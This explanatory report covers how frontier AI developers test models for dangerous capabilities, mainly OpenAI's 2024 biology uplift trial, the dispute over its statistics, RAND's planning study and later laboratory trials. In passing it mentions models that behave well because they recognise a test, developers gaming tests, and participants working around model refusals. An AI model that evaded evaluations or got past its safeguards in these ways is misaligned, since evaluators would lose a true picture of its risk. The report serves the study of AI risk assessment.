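# Dangerous-capability research published by AI developers' own risk-assessment teams

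## What do developers' risk-assessment teams do, and what would make their work science?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each tests its new models for abilities that could contribute to death or damage on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research faster than people can supervise it. An assessment team is the in-house unit that does this testing. OpenAI's Preparedness team is the clearest example because the company gave it a name, a leader and a written mandate.

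These teams also publish experiments with human volunteers, papers on method, and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred programming problems with a point for every program that runs correctly, and it lets people compare models. Some of this work looks like ordinary science, while some is closer to a lift inspection, where somebody runs the prescribed checks and fills in the form. Telling the two apart takes care because the same people do both and often report them in the same document.

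### The 2023 proposal

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test systematically for the worst harms a model might make possible, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable upheaval in the social and political order. Evaluations at the time mostly measured things like bias, truthfulness and toxic language. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the rest came from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes.

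A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make severe harm easier, and an alignment evaluation tests whether it is prone to use such skills harmfully. In Google DeepMind's "Make-me-say" game, an early example of the first kind, the model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word, which gives a fairly harmless measure of skill at manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment to be harder to establish, since good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. Their rule of thumb avoids this difficulty by treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The judgement then depends mostly on measuring ability.

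The proposal also held that nothing could replace testing by the developer, whose researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders get. But it suggested that the internal testers be independent of the people who build the models and report directly to the company's leaders, and that outside researchers and auditors work alongside them. It recommended delaying a training run, or pausing one already under way, if the results were bad enough. It also acknowledged that testing can miss some problems, including dangers that nobody has thought of and models that behave well because they have recognised the test.

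### The teams and their frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company may not release a model that could give a beginner real help with a known biological weapon until it has strong protections against misuse. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later listed twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

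OpenAI announced its team in October 2023 in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. The team, led by Aleksander Mądry, was to track, evaluate and forecast catastrophic risks in four areas (persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help), and to write and maintain the company's policy on them. OpenAI published that policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023. The framework made the team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and for regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company (OpenAI, 2023). The team therefore helped write the rules, ran the tests they require, and was responsible for research that might show the rules to be wrong.

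The arrangement has since become less clear to outsiders. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team and split its work by subject among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The two accounts agree that the work is divided by subject but disagree about whether a team remains above those divisions. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to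 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

At Anthropic, this work is done by the Alignment Science team and the Frontier Red Team (a red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points). Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes both teams as working on threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm could happen, and consulting specialists in the relevant fields. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has chapters on regular risk reports and outside review of those reports.

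Unlike the other developers, Google DeepMind names no assessment team in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company writes that responsibilities run across all levels of the organisation, and it leaves decisions on remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises this part as thin. In practice, readers identify the company's assessment researchers by the papers they sign, starting with the 2023 proposal.

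### From a feared harm to a release decision

Biology illustrates the whole process, which OpenAI has described in the most detail. The process starts with a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria: somebody can describe a plausible causal path to the harm, tests can measure the ability behind it, the harm is severe, people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and the damage is immediate or irreparable.

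Three areas meet those criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Persuasion was on the 2023 list, but OpenAI dropped it in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Roughly 70% of entrants had stressed persuasion when OpenAI had earlier invited the public to propose overlooked dangers. What a team measures depends on choices like this one, made before testing begins.

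Next the company specifies which model abilities could lead to the harm. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with only basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or carry out the full production cycle by itself once connected to the equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. In the Critical case, it also committed to halting development until it had worked out which safeguards would be enough.

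"Counterfactual assistance" is another name for uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the resources they already have:

uplift = (performance with the model and existing resources) − (performance with existing resources alone)

Suppose volunteers with a search engine complete 40 of 100 steps in a laboratory plan, and similar volunteers who also have the model complete 55. The model's uplift is 15 steps. A model that recites a textbook perfectly may provide no uplift, because people can already get the textbook from a library. OpenAI's 2024 biology study measured uplift directly, with human participants.

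Trials of that kind are slow, so most routine testing examines the model without human participants. OpenAI asks its models questions about five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. The company calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" and gives each an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the actual threshold.

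A test score means little unless the testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, an effort called elicitation. One simple method is to ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step. This raised GPT-3's performance considerably, but researchers demonstrated it only many months after the model's release. OpenAI tests with the most powerful settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffold available. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps, such as a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A model that uses a scaffold to work towards a goal without step-by-step human direction is called an agent. An agent told to find a flaw in a server, for example, chooses its own commands until it succeeds or gives up.

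The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as sessions with human experts or a study in a real laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges the safeguards. The group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The public gets a system card, a report published with the model that includes its risk evaluations. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that the group had placed both models below High in all three areas. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level.

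Google DeepMind takes a similar approach but adds a safety margin by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The margin is meant to keep a fast-improving model from passing a danger point between two rounds of testing. For the automation of AI research, the company uses its own rate of progress as evidence as well as test results, because nobody outside is likely to put much more effort into speeding up that research than it does. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI also leaves room for judgment based on all the evidence, and neither company lets a score alone decide a release.

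### Running the tests and testing the tests

Once the tasks, cut-off scores and reporting line exist, testing each new model is administration. It needs competence and honesty, and a company that skipped it would be reckless, but it produces a score on a test somebody else has already built. Research means finding out something not known before, including whether the test works.

This is a live question, because automated tests measure stand-ins. A model may answer written questions about laboratory faults very well and still be of little use to a nervous beginner at a bench, or the reverse. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall. If a test flags five models and four of them really have the dangerous ability, its precision is 4/5; if eight models in all have the ability, its recall is 4/8. To work out either figure you have to know, from some independent source,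 which models truly have the ability. Repeating the test will never supply that. A trial with people might, or laboratory work, which is roughly the role OpenAI gives its deep dives. (A deep dive can become routine as well, if it is the same panel of experts asking the same questions of every model.)

Weak elicitation produces test scores below a model's true ability, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Contamination raises scores because the model saw the tasks or their solutions in training, as when the answers to a coding test are on a public website that went into the training data. A benchmark can also become saturated. If three successive models score 97, 98 and 98%, the benchmark no longer separates them, even if their abilities differ. Measuring any of these errors is research, even though the finding is about a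 test rather than about biology or hacking.

The thresholds need the same scrutiny. OpenAI (2023) called its first set "speculative" and wrote that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". By that account, the company could not safely leave its framework to administrators.

### Five tests of science

A publication from an assessment team has a stronger claim to be science the more of these statements are true of it.

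1. The answer could have gone against the developer. Some possible result, which the team could have recognised as such beforehand, would have cost the company a delay, expensive safeguards or a public embarrassment.
2. Others can repeat the work. They need the tasks, the scoring rules, an account of the elicitation, and access to the same model or a comparable one.
3. Outsiders reviewed it, and were free to say that it was wrong.
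4. Others used or corrected it. Rival developers ran the benchmark, or somebody found the broken questions in it.
5. It changed later assessments. The team dropped a test, moved a threshold or judged a model differently because of what it had found.

The opening test is easy to misapply because it requires working out which result would actually have hurt the developer. A finding that a model is dangerously capable also advertises a powerful product, even though it looks like bad news for the developer, and a low score on a hard benchmark may do the developer no harm.

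Some of this work can be hard to repeat because it carries an information hazard, a risk that publishing true information helps someone cause harm. For example, anyone could train another model on a published set of weapons questions with expert answers. Shevlane and colleagues saw the same danger in publishing results, elicitation techniques and specially trained models. They also wanted some tests kept private because a developer that trains its model on a test, by accident or on purpose, learns nothing from the good score that results. They compared doing this on purpose to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Secrecy can therefore be sound scientific practice, but it can also hide a poor experiment, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell which is the case. When a team withholds its materials, it matters much more whether anyone outside the company saw them in confidence and could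 publish a dissenting view.

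## What did OpenAI's 2024 biology study find?

On 31 January 2024, six weeks after publishing its safety framework, OpenAI reported an experiment on whether GPT-4, then its most powerful large language model (LLM), could help people find the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. One hundred people worked through a set of research tasks, half with GPT-4 and half without. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Critics soon argued that OpenAI had chosen a statistical test that hid a real effect.

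The team wanted to build a "tripwire", a test that would show with reasonable confidence whether a model had made dangerous biological information easier to get. GPT-4 had been public since March 2023, so no release depended on the result, though a large gain would still have been awkward for OpenAI, which was selling the model.

### Who took part and what they did

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average except for their access to GPT-4, so the difference between their average scores estimates the uplift from the model.

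People in the internet-only arms could use search engines, databases, articles and what they already knew. They were disqualified for any use of generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines, and a proctor watched the experts' screens in person. That rule matters more here than in most experiments. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials. One of them expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients who do not receive the drug usually cannot get it.

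Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat:

- ideation, or choosing what to make
- acquisition, or getting hold of it
- magnification, or producing more of it
- formulation, or preparing it for use
- release

Every participant attempted all five tasks in a random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different biological agent and a different process, so nobody could combine their answers into a plan for one weapon. OpenAI also ran background checks on the participants, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and did not publish the tasks or marking schemes.

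OpenAI measured five outcomes. Three were scores from 1 to 10 for accuracy (including the key steps of a task), completeness (including the practical details those steps require) and innovation (offering new approaches). A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology gave the scores, a second specialist confirmed them, and an AI model checked them again. The other two outcomes were the time people took and their own ratings of each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

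The human markers were not told which answers came from people with access to GPT-4. This blinding was probably imperfect, since answers written with the model tended to be longer and more detailed, so an experienced marker might have guessed which ones they were.

A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy marks for the more advanced steps that depended on it, because in a real attempt the early failure would have prevented the later steps. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that under this rule, somebody who made one early mistake and got the rest right would score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. He thought researchers could learn more from which steps people missed, and why, than from the total scores.

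### Two different versions of GPT-4

The experts and the students did not use the same model.

| Cohort | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | 25 people, internet only | 25 people, internet plus a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly |
| 50 students | 25 people, internet only | 25 people, internet plus the standard GPT-4, with its safeguards |

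OpenAI gave the research version only to experts because it was sensitive, and let them use it only at a secure site, with their phones confiscated. The students' version sometimes refused to answer, and they spent a good deal of time trying to get around the refusals. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'.

This makes it impossible to say why the experts gained more. They may have asked better questions, as their more detailed prompts suggest, or benefited from a model that refused less. The study also didn't test novices with a no-refusals model, the combination that worries many people most. OpenAI addressed this in its next version of the test, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the ordinary model or a no-refusals model.

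As part of the elicitation effort, everyone in the model arms received training in how to prompt GPT-4, but nobody had to use it, and a small fraction of both cohorts never did. OpenAI defended this as realistic, since an attacker might also underrate the tool. The scores therefore measure the effect of having GPT-4 available, which is likely to be smaller than the effect of using it well.

### The scores

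OpenAI found gains on two of the five measures.

| Measure | Experts with the model | Students with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | no gain | no gain |
| Time taken | no saving | no saving |
| Self-rated difficulty (1–10) | no clear difference | no clear difference |

With GPT-4, both students and experts were more accurate on almost every task. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it. However, OpenAI warned against comparing the two groups, because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

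The gain in completeness is harder to interpret. GPT-4 writes long answers full of relevant detail, while a person searching the web may leave out details they found and considered important. Some of the difference could therefore come from what people wrote down rather than what they learned. Innovation scores were low in every group, perhaps because people stuck to well-known methods that they expected to work. Each task took about 20 to 30 minutes with or without the model.

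An average can also hide large gains by a few people, which a tripwire should catch. Suppose 25 people each score 4 out of 10 without a model. If the model raises everyone's score to 5, the average rises by one point and nobody is close to succeeding. The average rises by the same amount if the model raises five people's scores to 9 and doesn't help the other twenty, but now five people are close to a full answer. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. Only a 10 represented completing the stage, but the company chose 8 as a reasonable level for concern.

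More people scored at least 8 with the model than without it on almost every task. The largest gap that critics picked out was on formulation, where 4 of 25 experts reached 8 with the model and 1 of 25 did without it. OpenAI compared these counts using Barnard's exact test, which suits yes-or-no results from small groups, and found no significant difference. Only five experts reached 8 on formulation, so chance could explain the gap. If GPT-4 had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least four of those five in the model group about one time in six. A cut-off of 7 produced similar results. Outside the ideation task, too few people scored 9 or 10 for those cut-offs to be useful.

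### Correcting for many tests

A difference between two groups can arise by chance, since one of them may happen to contain better researchers. The usual check is the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. OpenAI compared the groups' averages using one-sided t-tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, in this case an improvement.

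It ran such a test for every measure, every task and both cohorts, and luck gets more chances as the number of tests grows. If the tests are independent and there is no real effect anywhere, the probability of at least one false positive among *c* tests is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^c

When no real effect exists and each test uses a 5% significance threshold, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, as *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* shows. With 25 tests, the chance is 72%.

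The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Etymologia* (2015), a short article on the term, gives the example of five tests, each of which must reach 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 to keep the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%. It also notes that a stricter threshold makes it easier to miss a real effect. After this correction, none of the differences in OpenAI's study was significant. A second kind of test, which compares ranks instead of averages, gave the same result.

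How much could a trial of this size have missed? Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the smallest effect that a trial can detect with a given power is

d = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2 ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of people in each arm. The effect *d* is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal curve and depend on the significance threshold and the power. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test and 80% power:

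- At a threshold of 0.05, d = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.70.
- At a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 25 = 0.002, d = (2.878 + 0.842) × √(2 ÷ 25) ≈ 1.05.

OpenAI did not state the divisor it used, so 25 is an assumption based on one test for each pairing of five measures with five tasks in a single cohort. Counting both cohorts would raise the divisor to 50 and make the threshold even stricter.

If we also assume that scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points on the ten-point scale, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 1.3 points without the correction and 1.9 points with it. The experts' observed gain in accuracy was smaller, at 0.88 points. If GPT-4's true effect were half a standard deviation, which is not trivial, a single test would detect it about 55% of the time without the correction and about 13% of the time with it. Raising that 13% to 80% would take about 111 people in each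 arm, or 444 in all.

OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects, partly because of limited money and time and partly because of an information hazard. Each run of the experiment teaches another group of people something about making biological weapons, and the number grows if other developers run their own. OpenAI wanted to expose as few people as it could, but a smaller trial has less statistical power. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to sample sizes in animal experiments, recommends planning fewer statistical tests, which can increase power without adding participants.

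### The footnote

OpenAI reported that the gains in accuracy were not significant. It added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant".

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, based his critique on that sentence. He accepted the study's design but objected to its analysis. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher makes many comparisons without a particular hypothesis and reports whichever one is significant. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious question from the beginning, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. By correcting for dozens of tests, he said, the company had underreported a risk, probably by accident.

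A technical point also supports him. The same people did all five tasks, and markers scored accuracy and completeness from the same answers, so the results are likely to be correlated. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this. Statisticians widely consider it too strict when there are many correlated tests, according to *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling*.

But the same overlap weakens another of Marcus's arguments. He observed that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with the model than without it, and compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. Coin tosses are independent, but if the model arm happened to include a few stronger biologists, they would have raised the count on every task, so five results in the same direction are weaker evidence than five coins would be. He also wrote that experts were four times more likely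 to succeed at formulation with the model, which correctly describes 4 in 25 against 1 in 25, but only five people succeeded across both groups.

The harder problem is that OpenAI reported no main outcome fixed in advance. Total accuracy, total completeness and the number of people above the cut-off could each seem a natural choice. Five measures and two cohorts give ten possible totals, and someone could choose whichever one passes after seeing the results. Correcting for ten tests, which guards against this, would put the threshold at 0.005. The footnote gives no p-value, so readers cannot tell whether the result would have passed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it meant the experts, the students or both together. The experts are the better guess, since the students' gain of 0.25 could pass such a test only if their scores had been remarkably similar.

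Marcus proposed using a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test. A later laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), registered one main outcome before the analysis, which avoids this particular dispute.

### Which mistake costs more?

OpenAI criticized its own statistics more radically than Marcus did. It wrote that much of modern statistical practice aims to prevent false positives. This is sensible in a medical trial, where a false positive can put a useless drug on the market. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a false positive leads to further testing or unneeded safeguards, while a false negative lets a dangerous model pass. The company concluded that false negatives could be much more harmful in these tests and that future work should choose its methods accordingly.

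If Marcus's objection is right, the team should ask one question and keep the usual threshold of 0.05, which would make this trial evidence that GPT-4 helped. But if OpenAI's point is right, even 0.05 may be too strict, because it doesn't account for the harm of missing a danger. A team might accept a one-in-five chance of a false alarm if the alarm only triggers a larger trial. It might also ask how large an effect the data can rule out, instead of whether the effect is zero.

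"At most a mild uplift" describes the effect OpenAI observed, but the trial was too small to rule out a larger one. With the assumed standard deviation of 1.8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain in accuracy runs from about −0.1 to 1.9 points. This is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and it includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as the one observed.

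OpenAI stressed the harm of false negatives, so it is odd that it used a correction that produces more of them. Still, the argument is public because OpenAI printed the footnote, described its tests in an appendix and posted data for download. Outsiders could check the analysis, but they could not repeat the experiment without the tasks and marking schemes. The team also criticised its own method in print, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only meeting a requirement of its safety framework.

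Later papers mostly repeat the study's main result, that the gain was not statistically significant. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) list the trial under "no statistically significant uplift" and conclude that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. A more recent review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also describes the gain as mild and non-significant. Neither description is false, but a non-significant result in a trial this small is weak evidence of safety.

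OpenAI wrote that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer probably changes as laboratory technology becomes easier to obtain. Better statistics would not have resolved this. The safety framework has the same gap as the experiment, because it doesn't quantify "meaningful" assistance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Amazon, later defined "material" uplift in advance as a gain that is both statistically significant and of meaningful size. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Requiring both guards against treating a tiny gain in a huge trial as a danger, but a large gain could still fail to reach statistical significance in a small trial.

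### The RAND study

In the same month, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an experiment on the same subject with a very different design. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play attackers and write a full plan. Each of the four scenarios had three teams of three people. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name.

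| | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 individuals | 12 main teams of three |
| Time allowed | up to 5 hours | 7 weeks, up to 80 hours per person |
| Work | five set research tasks | one complete written plan |
| Models | GPT-4, with a no-refusals version for experts | two unnamed models with safeguards |
| Main scale | 1–10 for accuracy | 1–9 for viability |
| Difference with a model | +0.88 experts, +0.25 students | −0.22 |

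Eight specialists judged each plan, four on its biology and four on its security and operations. They scored the plans separately, met to discuss disagreements, and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so a plan had to do well on both to score highly overall. Scores of 4 and 9, for instance, give √(4 × 9) = 6, while the ordinary average would be 6.5.

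Plans from teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for teams with a model. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, so chance could easily have produced it. Teams with one model scored 0.12 higher than teams with only the internet, and teams with the other scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. None of the plans was satisfactory.

A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third consisted of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. However, its members credited their success on the biology to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model.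 The score is also somewhat inflated, because the plan didn't go through the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

This trial had even less statistical power than OpenAI's because it had so few teams and they differed so much. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 on their nine-point scale. Their published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so an *observed* difference would need to be roughly 1.0 to be significant. If the true difference had been 1.0, the trial would have missed it about half the time.

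The two results do not really contradict each other, because RAND's data are compatible with both a harmful effect of more than a point and a helpful one of about three-quarters of a point. OpenAI suggested that the conclusions differed because of its larger sample, its scoring, its short individual tasks, and its use of the research version of GPT-4. The last reason is plausible, at least for the experts. Most of the RAND teams that used one of the two models complained that it would not answer their questions, and several fell back on ordinary searches. RAND may partly have measured how well the safeguards worked, whereas OpenAI's expert arm came closer to measuring the model's capability.

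RAND's statement that planning an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023 is therefore stronger than its data support. Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their findings, since neither had tested whether anyone could build anything. RAND did not treat its result as permanent. A year later, another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), reached a much more worrying conclusion about newer models.

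The two studies are also not entirely independent. Gryphon designed and marked OpenAI's tasks, and two of RAND's eight judges were affiliated with Gryphon. Peppin and colleagues found that the firm had been involved in three of the four early studies they compared. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have the expertise to judge such plans, but anything missing from one firm's idea of a good answer would affect several results.

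### Information is only part of making a weapon

Both experiments tested whether people could write down what to do. OpenAI said that information alone does not create a biological threat and that its tasks did not test success in the laboratory. It thought the physical work could be a sizable obstacle for people with a student's level of experience.

The team also found more dangerous material online than it expected, including detailed procedures and troubleshooting advice. Biological attacks are still rare, so OpenAI inferred that the main obstacle was probably something other than information, such as access to a laboratory or hands-on expertise. If so, a model could raise accuracy scores by several points with little effect on the real risk. This may change, though, because laboratories that run experiments for remote customers could make written knowledge much more useful. The same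 gain in accuracy would then matter more.

Several other limits probably made GPT-4 look less helpful than it could have been. Participants could not use its web browsing or data analysis tools. They worked alone, although some past attackers had worked in groups, and they had only hours, while a real attacker might have months. The time limit may not have mattered much for these tasks, since 98 of the 100 participants finished and the median time was about three hours. OpenAI also tested only known threats, because it thought models would probably speed up access to existing knowledge before they could help anyone invent something new.

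It is also uncertain how far the results extend beyond the five tasks. Each task concerned a different agent, so Walsh's criticism that OpenAI used a single threat scenario is not quite right. But every participant received the same five tasks, and OpenAI could not be sure that they captured everything important about each stage. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the general point that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on untested routes. The results also apply only to one model at one time, and testing a new model requires recruiting new participants.

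OpenAI's routine tests avoid that expense by asking the models directly about the same five stages. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI designed the questions with Gryphon and used another model to grade the answers. Such a test cannot measure uplift because it has no comparison group working from the internet alone.

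## How has the testing of biological risk developed since?

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced an experiment in which people would do laboratory work with help from an AI model. Participants in OpenAI's earlier study had only written down what they would do, and had used GPT-4 through text alone. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) planned to test whether GPT-4o, which could also handle images and speech, helped experts carry out a safe, standard procedure and fix anything that went wrong.

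The published experiment differed from that plan. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In early runs, volunteers found the version of ChatGPT with video and speech distracting, and it often mentioned a red button that the machine did not have. The researchers switched to o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and had people type their questions.

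Ten people attempted a harmless procedure that took about three days, five with o1 and the internet and five with only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, with brief advice from a specialist for those who had got stuck, the totals were four with o1 and three without. If o1 had made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would still have fallen in the o1 group by chance about one time in four.

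Romero-Severson and colleagues doubted that statistical significance was the right goal for such trials, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They wanted researchers to record where each person goes wrong and turn those difficulties into automated tests that developers can run on every new model. They also recommended tasks that hardly anyone can finish without a model, since an easy task leaves little room for a model to help.

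*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024. It had eight participants and found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. The hint is weak, though, because the tasks were fairly basic.

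### Large gains on paper, small ones in the laboratory

By 2025, models were helping people much more with written work. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude 4 models and found far fewer critical failures in them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices who used several companies' models on computer-based biology problems outperformed experts as well as novices who had only the internet.

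The largest laboratory trial so far had a different result. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025. Shortly before, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for the trial's 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

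Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that imitate the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
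|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was negligible (p = 0.759). The difference in cell culture was nearly significant among all participants (p = 0.059) and significant among those who attended regularly (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they considered each one a separate skill.

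So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further through the work, with the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

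Models that beat virologists on a written test helped beginners so little because the questions in such tests come from experts, who know the technical terms and what information matters. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and people with access to the models chose correctly about as often as people without it. Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture either. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

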